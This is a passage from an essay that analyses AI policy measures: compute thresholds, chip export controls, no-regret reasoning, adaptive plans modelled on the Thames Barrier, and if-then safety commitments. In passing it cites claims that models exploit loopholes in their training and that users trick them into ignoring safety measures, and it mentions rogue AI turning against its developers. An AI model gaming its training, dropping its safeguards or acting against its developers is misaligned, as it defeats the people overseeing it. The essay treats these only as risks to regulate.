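Ball argues that such thresholds will age badly. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, and a company could build an equally dangerous system far below the threshold. Distillation has a similar effect. Meanwhile, computing power gets cheaper, so the threshold also comes to cover more small companies whose models are no longer remarkable.

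Any fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. Ball points out that if DNA suppliers screen every order longer than 50 units, a criminal can order pieces of 49 and join them. A developer could similarly stop a training run just short of a legal limit and improve the model by other means. Zarkesh makes a related objection to pacing AI by pretraining loss, which is only a very rough indicator of harm because later training and safety filters also affect what a model does. Training compute is a rough indicator for the same reason.

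Ball would regulate companies instead of models, so a company that spends billions on AI research would have duties whatever the size of its latest model. This solves much of the ageing problem, though a small newcomer with one dangerous model could escape regulation. California's SB 53, which Ball supported, combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations but reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

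President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but several laws still use compute thresholds. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ figure, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change its number without new legislation, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year. These provisions largely address the complaint that thresholds become outdated, if officials use them.

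Most of this criticism concerns execution. A threshold that nobody updates is a badly written rule, but requiring 20 companies to report still provides more information than having no requirement, even if the rule misses two others. The rule could do more harm than good if officials assume that everything below the threshold is safe. Ball fears a broader harm, that early rules will lock society into a bad arrangement. This is a stronger objection to licensing than to reporting, because licensing determines who may compete.

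### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Many people worried about AI welcomed this. The controls targeted a product that few companies could make, and they might give careful developers more time. Muehlhauser later listed the controls among the more concrete examples of progress on the worst AI risks. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) supported the aim to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance and leadership" in AI, and it has campaigned for tighter controls.

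Critics reply that the controls push China to do without American chips. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei. If it can't, Huawei gains a large guaranteed market and the money to improve its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 for roughly this reason. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but the mechanism is plausible.

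Suppose, again with invented figures, that without controls China would have 60 units of computing power today and 150 in 2035. With controls it has 30 today, but its own industry grows faster and gives it 180 in 2035. The controls then halve China's computing power if the decisive period is now, but raise it by a fifth if that period is 2035. Someone who wants China to have less computing power should favour the controls if they expect powerful AI soon and oppose them if they expect it late, so the controls fail the test of dates that Clark applied to chip factories.

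Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, which is evidence against the claim that self-reliance has already cancelled the effect of the controls. It's weaker evidence that the controls caused the gap, since Huawei started well behind.

There are signs of the effect critics predicted. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has adapted its models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so Huawei may still have a long way to go. American policy has also wavered, which makes it harder to attribute later results to strict controls. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

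The controls also do too little on their own, because distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from American chips without owning any. They could even do net harm, however far Huawei is behind Nvidia. Zarkesh blames Anthropic's hawkish attitude to China for holding back international cooperation. If preventing a catastrophe eventually requires the American and Chinese governments to agree on a slowdown, years of economic conflict could do more harm than the extra time the controls provide does good.

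### How often the critics alleged harm

Critics have argued that all four of these measures could do more harm than good, but these are also among the most disputed measures in the field. A fairer sample has to come from lists that people made before the criticism. Three such lists give 15 measures.

- Muehlhauser named six aims in 2020 and 2021. They were strategic research, methods for gaining high assurance that a system is safe, awareness of how hard such assurance is, some lines of alignment research, field-building, and advice for officials (Open Philanthropy published the 2020 list).
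- Specialists gave 98% support to seven practices in 2023. The sample takes the five with the highest average scores.
- Clark called four actions "no regret" in 2025.

The table gives the strongest published criticism of what each measure would achieve. Two of the critics are new. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that companies mean very different things by red-teaming, and warned that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the American government's testing scheme for relying on "trusted partners" without established criteria for choosing them.

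| Measure | Strongest criticism | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic research | Years of work produced little agreement (Muehlhauser) | Too little |
| High-assurance methods | Safety work can make companies complacent (DiGiovanni) | Wrong sign |
| Awareness of the difficulty | Company leaders talk about the risk but don't do enough (Bengio) | Too little |
| Alignment research | Human feedback helped start a commercial race (critics of Christiano) | Wrong sign |
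| Field-building | Trained people join companies that are racing (Bengio) | Wrong sign |
| Advice for officials | It may not matter much (Muehlhauser's colleagues) | Too little |
| Risk assessment before release | Fear of lawsuits may keep assessments short (workshop participants) | Execution |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Models' failures are getting harder to measure (Zarkesh) | Too little |
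| Outside audits | A less careful rival may overtake (workshop participants) | Wrong sign |
| Restrictions on use | Limits on access concentrate power (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Wrong sign |
| Red-teaming | It can become theatre (Feffer and colleagues) | Execution |
| Independent testing bodies | No criteria for trusted partners (Federation of American Scientists) | Execution |
| Monitoring the economy | Not enough if AI comes soon (Clark) | Too little |
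| Chip factories and electricity | They may bring dangerous AI sooner (Bostrom, on hardware) | Wrong sign |
| Security at AI companies | Companies may abandon security that is too strict (Clark) | Execution |

All 15 measures have critics, but only six face the argument that they do more harm than good as their strongest criticism. For five, the strongest criticism is that they do too little, and for four, it is that people carry them out badly. Displacement is never the strongest criticism, although it is a secondary one for some alignment research.

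Some of these classifications are debatable. Audits might belong under execution, because the feared harm arises only if rivals don't follow, and moving them would leave five wrong-sign cases. Audits, capability tests and independent testing bodies also overlap, and counting them as one measure with a wrong-sign criticism would give six cases out of 13. The wrong-sign share therefore ranges from about a third to a little under half.

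Only two of the six wrong-sign arguments allege harm that has already happened. Critics of human feedback say it helped launch a race, and Bengio says researchers now work for companies that may be "pushing humanity towards the brink". The other four are mostly predictions about what would happen if, for example, a company became complacent.

The 40% isn't an estimate of how many measures do harm. Suppose that one measure in ten is harmful, and that critics publish a wrong-sign argument against 90% of the harmful ones and 35% of the good ones. The share of measures facing such an argument is

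0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.35 ≈ 0.4.

But if half of all measures are harmful, and critics attack 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the good ones, the share attacked is also 0.4. Without knowing how reliable the critics are, we can't tell these cases apart.

Critics also write more about prominent measures. Thousands of people have an opinion about Anthropic, but few have reason to criticise government surveys of how businesses use AI. If those surveys grew into a large programme that affected taxes or immigration, someone would probably find a way they could backfire. Criticism of economic monitoring may therefore be mild partly because it gets little attention, and not only because it is safe.

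The outcomes are also mostly unknown, because these measures are meant to improve how the arrival of transformative AI turns out, and most of that hasn't happened yet. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew its grant to OpenAI based on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of AI. People who have worked there still disagree about this.

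## Objections to no-regret reasoning in AI policy

Some critics object to individual measures, while others object to the whole practice of looking for actions that nobody will regret. The simplest objection to the practice is that every action uses some resources.

### What a safe measure uses up

A government survey of how businesses use AI takes money, economists' time, a minister's attention and perhaps the only time a legislature has for AI that year. Skilled people may be the scarcest of these resources. IFP, the think tank behind the 23 "low-regret" recommendations, is still advertising for people to build the AI projects it has proposed. It also thinks many other proposals for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks are poorly targeted.

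The usual no-regret test leaves out the other measures that a measure may displace when it compares that measure only with doing nothing. Suppose a legislature has time for one bill. The survey is worth +2 if AI progress is slow and +1 if it is fast, whether the risk is severe or mild. A law requiring companies to report accidents is worth +1 if progress is slow, +6 if it is fast and the risk is severe, and +2 if it is fast and the risk is mild. Both bills are no-regret compared with doing nothing, but neither is no-regret compared with the other, because the survey is better if progress is slow and the reporting law is better if it is fast.

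The sensible reply is to compare each measure with its best alternative, but few measures will then remain no-regret, and legislators will have to think about probabilities again. They may not need to agree on much, because if the two fast scenarios are equally likely, the reporting law is better unless the chance of slow progress is above 75%.

The best alternative also depends on what the same money can buy. Ball told Wiblin that many American agencies had cut staff and had salary money left over, but couldn't spend it on AI because AI comes out of a separate IT budget. If such an agency decided not to buy a testing tool from its IT budget, it couldn't use the savings to hire another inspector.

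Political attention is harder to measure, but modest bills seem to use less of it. Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that German and Japanese reporters had contacted him about SB 1047. The bill's opponents were especially angry about its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, which they dismissed as science fiction. The narrower SB 53 caused far less argument.

### Too weak for the worst case

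Modest bills may be easy to pass because they do little. Even Clark thought the "no regret" measures on the 2025 list would almost certainly be too weak if powerful AI arrived by 2027. A more serious worry is that passing them makes stronger action less likely, because a politician who has voted for an AI law can tell the public that the problem is being dealt with.

The invented choice between a monitoring office and binding rules shows how much this matters. If the risk is severe, the office is worth 5 and the rules are worth 40. If setting up the office makes the rules 12.5 percentage points less likely to pass in time, the expected loss is

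0.125 × 40 = 5,

which cancels the office's whole benefit in that scenario. But if the office's findings make the rules 12.5 points more likely, its value doubles to 10.

Ball's complaint about the European Union's AI Act suggests that a law can reassure voters before anyone has decided what companies must do. He says its 110 pages amount to an instruction to do a good job with AI. Companies ask what a good job is, officials ask the companies what they think, and he expected this to continue for another five years. Colorado passed a law modelled partly on the act and then kept delaying it.

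There is little evidence on whether modest AI laws reduce the pressure for stronger ones. California had already passed SB 53 when Amodei called in 2026 for a law to block dangerous models, so the modest law didn't satisfy everyone, but we can't tell how many legislators it satisfied.

Supporters of small steps reply that these steps prepare governments for larger ones. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that it is too early to write detailed policy for superintelligence, since nobody knows what such systems will be like. Leicht expects politicians to become willing to take drastic measures, both wise and disastrous, after human-level AI is in wide use. By then, many office workers may be losing their jobs, and countries without access to the best AI may feel threatened enough to start wars. Leicht therefore recommends preparing now for the effects on jobs, spreading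 access to AI more evenly and helping officials understand the technology, so they can make the big decisions calmly.

This plan needs a substantial gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Leicht expects the gap to last years and says the argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. If the gap lasted only three months, even a well-informed ministry might still be drafting its first bill when superintelligence arrived. The reply is therefore weakest in the fast, severe scenario that worries the critics most.

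### Early rules that last

Ball objects to early regulation mainly because society may be unable to escape its mistakes. Wiblin summarises several ways this could happen. A law might focus on rogue AI when the real danger is that a few people gain too much power. It might use the wrong tool, such as a compute threshold, or give authority to a body that the AI industry comes to control.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball gives the example of how future AI will learn new skills on the job. Engineers might give a model a very large working memory, so that it can consult everything it has done, or they might let it permanently change its internal settings as it gains experience. Ball thinks the first approach would require few changes to how we govern AI, but the second would bring a new set of risks. For example, a safety test before release would be a much weaker guide to the behavior of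 a model that had been rewriting itself for six months. Ball doesn't want to write laws that assume either approach, though he accepts that some measures would help with both.

Ball began criticising SB 1047 the day after its text appeared in February 2024. The original bill would have created a regulator for the leading AI companies, and he feared that other interest groups would take it over. If AI threatened teachers' jobs, for instance, their unions might press an office meant to prevent catastrophes to keep AI out of classrooms. Nevada and Illinois have since passed laws against chatbots providing mental health services, which Ball considers interest-group politics.

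Later amendments made the bill more acceptable to Ball, but he still thought its liability provisions premature and disliked its compute threshold. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he writes that he already suspected models would soon create new biological and cyber risks. He wasn't confident enough about the threat's timing or nature to support even a light regulation, but he publicly promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model, released about a month after the final amendments, convinced him that models could now do this. A year later he supported SB 53, although it kept the threshold he disliked.

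Ball therefore accepts some early rules, but he wants more confidence in a forecast when acting on it would burden other people. He will bet his own money on his view of the future, but being 60 or 70% sure of it would not be enough for him to recommend a burdensome policy to millions of people.

Ball makes an exception where both the threat and the remedy are clear, as with quantum computers, which could break the codes that protect most private messages. Engineers can replace those codes before anyone builds a powerful enough machine, and Apple has already done so in iMessage. He thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar, though less clear-cut.

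Wiblin put the case for acting earlier to Ball. If governments wait until a risk arrives, they may not have time to build the institutions they need. If they start early, they can see how a rule works and improve it each year, as a software company does with a product. Wiblin added that AI will keep changing, so there will never be a moment when everything is clear. A reader of *How I Approach AI Policy* raised a related objection, which is that if politics becomes coarser and more populist, as Ball himself forecasts, wise policies may be impossible to pass by the time officials know what they are.

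Ball told Wiblin that little was lost when SB 1047 failed, because no catastrophe had occurred that it would have prevented. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for this. Even if the bill would have prevented a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 99% chance of no such disaster in the first year without it. Ball makes a stronger point when he notes that SB 53 achieved much of what its supporters wanted with far less conflict.

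The measures he expects to help in "a huge number of different worlds" include:

- transparency about how companies measure and reduce serious risks
- published descriptions of how a model should behave, with data on how often it does
- research on interpretability
- identity checks on people who buy large amounts of computing power
- technical standards that show whose AI agent is whose

He also supports legal protection for whistleblowers, and expects lawsuits and insurance to give companies a reason to be careful. He argues that these measures would be useful even if AI never became more than a very good chatbot, and this is a strong case that they are robust to how the technology develops. Some are less robust to bad governments. A system that traces every AI agent to its owner would help police catch fraudsters, but it could also help a dictator find critics.

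In a 2024 essay on GPT-2, Clark was more worried about government power itself. Because governments rarely give back the powers they receive, Clark increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences to develop AI, a worldwide shutdown and new bureaucracies. The essay's cautionary example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Clark thinks may have discouraged the building of reactors. Clark also warned that people who believe they are saving humanity may not notice how unpopular their ideas are, or how much opposition they are creating.

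Governments do sometimes give powers back. Trump revoked Biden's executive order requiring reports on large training runs less than 15 months after Biden signed it. But a president can revoke an order alone, whereas the legislature usually has to vote again to remove a power from a statute. Clark's warning also applies to the mildest institutions, including the government monitoring that the essay recommends. Even if a testing office has no power to block models today, it is an obvious place for a later government to put that power.

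### When one measure undermines another

Two measures that each look safe can still work badly together. In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five national security problems that AGI might create. It might give one country a sudden decisive weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, or act independently of human control, and the race to build it might lead to war. In a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to a summary by SMA (2025), an American defence research programme.

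The first problem and the last are in tension. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) advised the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the enemy could not retaliate. Looking seems prudent because a country that never looks could be taken by surprise, but the paper also warned that the search for superiority could trigger a conflict, and that what rivals believe about AGI may matter as much as what it can do.

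*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and racing, which means spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets AGI first and receives the larger prize.

Suppose, with invented figures, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Each country has an equal chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a country that races alone wins 80% of the time. If the winner raced, its AGI is more dangerous and costs both countries 4. A country that races alone can then expect

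0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 4 = 5.2.

The table also shows what happens if the search for a wonder weapon convinces both countries that coming first is worth 16.

| Value of coming first | Both go carefully | One races alone | Both race |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 each | 5.2 for the racer, 0.4 for the other | 2 each |
| 16 | 9 each | 10 for the racer, 1.6 for the other | 5 each |

When coming first is worth 10, a country that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too, because care gives it 6 and racing gives it 5.2. If it expects the rival to race, it should race. When coming first is worth 16, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and each ends up with 5, less than the 6 each gets when the prize is 10 and both are careful.

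The real figures are unknown, but other work reaches a similar conclusion. Root also models America and China and finds that wonder weapons make the competition less stable.

Keeping the search secret may not help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which countries don't know what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is already making companies cut corners. In the same collection, Karl Mueller discusses ways to stop countries attacking each other's AGI projects. One is to protect the projects, for instance by hiding them, and another is to reassure rivals by being open. A government can't both hide a data centre and be open about it,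 but it could strengthen the building and let inspectors see inside.

Sharing the benefits could also reduce the incentive to race. If an agreement raised the value of coming second from 2 to 6, being careful would be worth 11 to each country and racing alone 10.8, so restraint would again be stable. Leicht's proposal for wider access to AI has a similar purpose. But sharing the technology would undermine export controls and could give more amateurs access to dangerous knowledge, another of Mitre's five problems.

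These conflicts are a good reason to judge a group of measures together, but they don't show that every measure conflicts with another. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for amateurs to build a biological weapon, and it is hard to see how it would make China or America more eager to race. When better design can't remove a conflict, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, advises American policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than commit fully to either.

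### A label that can hide a premise

Calling a policy "no-regret" suggests that only an unreasonable person would oppose it. Companies, officials and campaigners all have reasons to give that impression, and each group's use of the phrase can hide a different disagreement.

Clark called investment in chip factories and electricity "no regret" while a co-founder of a company that needs enormous amounts of chips and electricity. The judgement may have been sincere and even correct, but calling the investment "no regret" obscured the disputed premise that more American computing power is good.

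Officials can use the "no-regret" label to explain why they have put off expensive decisions. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which some critics called a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball replies that this is "exactly the posture" governments should adopt while they don't know what transformative AI will be like. He answers the complaint about caution, but doesn't settle whether the plan's other aims are good, including American leadership in AI, which Abraham and colleagues say the plan emphasises.

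People often cite the idea of a race to argue against regulation, and this premise is also disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that deregulation would greatly worsen the threats AGI poses to national security, partly because models already exploit loopholes in their training and users can trick them into ignoring safety measures. If so, someone who cares only about national security could regret removing rules to win the race.

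Campaigners tend to use no-regret language to make a demand look modest. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, he pointed out that software companies have no general immunity from lawsuits over the harm they cause. This was a fair answer to people who thought the bill would make developers liable for the first time. But the more liability existing law already imposes, the less a new rule adds, so the bill's likely benefit is smaller as well as its burden.

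Softer phrases can hide even more disagreement. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) urges humility about AGI and asks what "prudent steps" we could take now. Almost everyone favours prudent steps, so people can accept the phrase while disagreeing about every policy it might cover. The best response to all of these speakers is to ask which future would make them regret the policy. Someone who can't think of one probably hasn't searched carefully. Ball gave a better answer when he admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible.

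### If only a halt would work

Some people think small safe measures are a distraction because only a worldwide halt to advanced AI development would prevent disaster. Ball told 80,000 Hours that this conclusion follows naturally if a model might turn against people while its developers are still training it, and if solving alignment could take a century or prove impossible. He associates these premises with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt. On these premises, a better incident-reporting law would improve the record of incidents but would not prevent extinction.

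Ball doubts the premises and thinks a global pause is impossible in practice. He thinks the policy that would suit people who hold weaker versions of the premises but still fear rogue AI is to treat computing power like uranium. Governments would license large purchases and monitor its use everywhere. He doubts that this is needed either, and says it would bring far more surveillance of private life than people are used to. Such a system could also be dangerous under a bad government.

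Wiblin replied that someone can take rogue AI seriously without wanting a halt or surveillance on that scale. Wiblin puts the chance of rogue AI at around 10% on the present course, which is high enough to require action but low enough for other risks and downsides to matter. Wiblin's suggestions included alignment and interpretability research, checks on training data, transparency rules, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that everything on the list would help in a wide range of circumstances.

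How sure does someone have to be of the premises before campaigning for a halt becomes the better use of their time? Suppose that if the premises are true, the risk of catastrophe is 99%, small measures do nothing, and a halt would cut the risk to 9%. If they are false, the risk is 10%, small measures cut it to 8%, and a halt would cut it to 5%. Suppose also that working on small measures achieves their full effect, while campaigning has a 2% chance of bringing about a halt. If *h* is the chance that the premises are true, campaigning reduces the risk on average by

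0.02 × 90*h* + 0.02 × 5(1 − *h*) = 0.1 + 1.7*h* percentage points,

and small measures reduce it by 2(1 − *h*) points. Campaigning is better if *h* is above about 51%.

The invented figures may overstate the value of both options, because they leave out any harm a halt might do, such as delaying new medicines, and are based on the small measures working as intended. Still, they show why Yudkowsky and Wiblin can both be reasoning sensibly. Someone who is nearly certain of the premises should campaign for the halt, and someone who gives them a one in five chance should work on the small measures.

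Some advocates of a halt also want governments to build an "off switch" first, meaning the technical and legal ability to stop AI development if they later decide they must. The monitoring this requires could also help against terrorists, so people who doubt that alignment is hard may still support part of the plan. A register of large data centres would be a fairly cheap start. The power to close those data centres would be much harder to agree on, since a halt would need it most and Ball and Clark would most fear a government keeping it.

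## Plans that change when warning signs appear

People who disagree about whether governments should be able to close data centres might still agree on what evidence would justify closing one. Adaptive plans build on agreements like that. Planners take a few steps now, choose warning signs to watch for, and prepare stronger steps to use only if those signs appear.

The invented choice between a monitoring office and binding rules shows why a plan that responds to warning signs is attractive. Rules that start today are worth +40 if the risk is severe, but −6 or −10 otherwise. The government could instead open the office now, draft the rules, and bring them into force only if the office finds signs of severe risk. If the office never made mistakes, this plan would be worth +1 if progress is slow, +45 if it is fast and the risk is severe, and +2 if it is fast and the risk is mild.

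A real office will raise some false alarms. If the chance of one is *f*, the plan averages 1 − 6*f* when progress is slow and 2 − 10*f* when the risk is mild, so it still beats doing nothing in both cases if *f* is below one in six. If the office recognises severe risk only half the time, the plan still averages 25 when the risk is severe. Rules that fail the no-regret test badly on their own can therefore come close to passing it as part of a plan that waits for evidence. However, these figures assume that the rules work just as well when they start late.

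### How an adaptive plan works

Water planners have developed the idea furthest. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out an eight-step method and tries it on a simplified version of a real Dutch problem, managing the lower Rhine for the next hundred years.

The planners first define success in measurable terms. For the Rhine, this meant no floods, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature. They then look for scenarios in which existing policy would miss these targets, and list actions that might help.

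For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting the targets, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its tipping point. A dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at half a metre, which might happen in 2060 or in 2110. Planners need only a rough estimate of this date, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the action's "sell-by date". Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing Dutch policy would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add another ten.

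The planners next join the actions into pathways, switching to a new action when the previous one stops working, and draw them like the lines on a metro map. The map shows which choices lead to a dead end. The Dutch could let the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, rise with the sea and build higher dikes, or use much bigger pumps to keep it at its present level. If they choose the pumps, they give up the option of storing more water by raising the lake.

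Once the planners have a few preferred pathways, they choose signposts, which are measurable developments that show which scenario is unfolding. They also set triggers, the signpost values at which a prepared action starts. The action might correct the plan, protect it from an outside threat or take advantage of good news. If the plan's basic assumptions have failed, the planners start again. The finished plan separates actions to take now, actions to take now to keep later options open, and actions to delay until a trigger is reached.

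It is hard to show that the method works. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, because nobody runs a rival plan alongside it. The Colorado River simulations offer some support, since strategies that added measures as conditions worsened avoided the largest regrets.

### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Its operators close the gates when a tide could spill over the walls upstream, and they have to close them more often as the sea rises. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, so the barrier becomes unreliable if it closes more than about 50 times a year on average.

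That limit is one of three thresholds in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's public flood defence body, the Environment Agency, began carrying out in 2012. The table combines the thresholds in Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the deadlines in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An extreme water level here means one with a 0.1% chance in any year. Heights are above the standard British reference for sea level.

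| Signpost | Threshold | Work to finish before then | Current deadline |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Extreme water level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 m | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 to 0.6 m | 2040 |
| Barrier closures | 50 a year on average | Raise some upstream defences by about 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Extreme water level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier | 2070 |

The work has to be complete by the time the water reaches the threshold, so the trigger for starting it must come much earlier. To have the next barrier ready by 2070, the agency intends to choose a design by 2040. Until then it is keeping seven options open, so it wants to secure land for all of them, although it won't need all the land.

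The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its guide *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows that the first full update brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050 and the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the earlier date for the walls came partly from a new simulation that included long tidal cycles as well as sea-level rise. The plan lets dates move but keeps the required heights fixed, which makes it harder for a later official to settle quietly for a lower wall.

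In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials now expected to need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes summarises the report in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, giving a cost of £20 billion or more and a construction time of up to 30 years. To finish a barrier by 2055, construction might have to start in 2025, so a decision in 2040 could come 15 years too late. According to the report, closures were also expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, well before the deadline for the walls that are supposed to keep closures below that number.

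The agency said it was "actively assessing options", according to the Greenwich Wire (2026). The monitoring has worked, because it revealed the problem decades before a likely flood. But nobody has yet committed the £20 billion, and the agency can't raise all the walls itself because it owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences (Environment Agency press release).

### If-then commitments

The nearest equivalent in AI is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, once an AI system reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, made the case for it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). (Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.)

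Karnofsky's main example is a commitment about chemical and biological weapons. It applies if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A company that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the danger approaches.

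The early company policies had the same general form. Anthropic's policy used "AI safety levels", loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI rated each model's risks from low to critical, and would release a model only if its risks were medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined critical levels of capability but decided case by case which safeguards each required, so outsiders could not know in advance exactly what it had promised.

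Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments appeal to people with opposite forecasts. People who expect dangerous models next year expect the safeguards then too, while people who expect such models in 50 years, or never, expect the company to do little more than run some tests. With a commitment in place, testers also know what to look for, and the company has a schedule for building its defences. If several companies try different versions, governments can later turn the ones that work into law.

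This is a good argument, and it explains why sixteen companies could sign the commitments in Seoul. But it requires the two sides to agree on which capability matters and which safeguard would be enough. They also have to agree that the "then" part would do good. If pausing would hand the lead to a less careful company, waiting for the right moment to pause doesn't remove the problem.

Testing for the capability is also difficult. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs a model and some equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless germ that presents similar difficulties, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests therefore measure something much easier, such as whether the model can answer questions about biology. A model that fails is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes is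 not necessarily dangerous, since it might answer the questions well without being able to help an amateur build the weapon.

Karnofsky's remedy is to build in a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established this.

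### How early the trigger has to be

The size of the buffer depends on how fast the capability grows and how long the safeguard takes to build. The evaluator METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Take a danger level of 400 hours on a measure like this, with the measure doubling every four months and a safeguard that takes a year to build. The measure doubles three times during that year, so work has to start at

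400 / (2 × 2 × 2) = 50 hours,

one eighth of the danger level. In general, if the safeguard takes *L* months and the measure doubles every *D* months,

trigger = danger level × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

| Time to build the safeguard | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 24 months | 0.02% | 1.6% | 12.5% |

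Each percentage is the share of the danger level at which work must begin. If the measure doubles every four months, work on a safeguard that takes two years, perhaps because it requires a new law and a new agency, must begin when the measure reaches 1.6% of the danger level. In the example, that is about six hours, which leading models have already passed. It may therefore be too late to wait for a warning sign before starting on slow safeguards.

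Early triggers also weaken the compromise that Karnofsky describes. A sceptic who expects the measure to double only every four years would think a trigger at one eighth of the danger level starts work on a one-year safeguard 11 years too soon. The sceptic might still accept its cheap parts. A government could hire the engineers and settle the design at one eighth, then leave the expensive construction until the measure reaches one half, if four months is enough to finish it. The Thames planners do something similar when they secure land for a barrier they may not build.

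Preparation therefore has value beyond its immediate results. If a trained office and a drafted law cut the time needed to respond from twelve months to four, the government can wait until the measure reaches 50% of the danger level instead of 12.5%, and it will know more when it decides.

### Paying to keep options open

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to government as a whole in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to respond, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight will take years (the lead-time problem). In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the ten years to about 15 and says that even a small chance of transformative AI in that period would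 be enough.

Winter and Bullock recommend reporting, audits, testing and whistleblower protection, as many others do. They also want governments to hire more experts than they currently need and to keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. They support security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models, and secure channels for sharing information between agencies and allies. They oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has anything to replace them.

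They also want regulators to be able to update definitions without a new law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but it shows how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date.

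Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place "only negligible burdens on AI companies", with taxpayers bearing the cost. This is true of hiring and of sharing information within government. The burden of the reporting rule also looks light. The companies it would have covered didn't object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

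The claim is weaker for the other measures, as they partly admit in their essay. Publishing information can reveal trade secrets. Audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reporting, and whistleblower laws could bring some frivolous lawsuits or help employees leave with valuable secrets. The security standards would be voluntary, but the government might require them for federal grants and contracts, and Clark warned that very strict security slows engineers down. It would be fairer to describe the downsides of the whole package as small if the rules are well written, rather than negligible.

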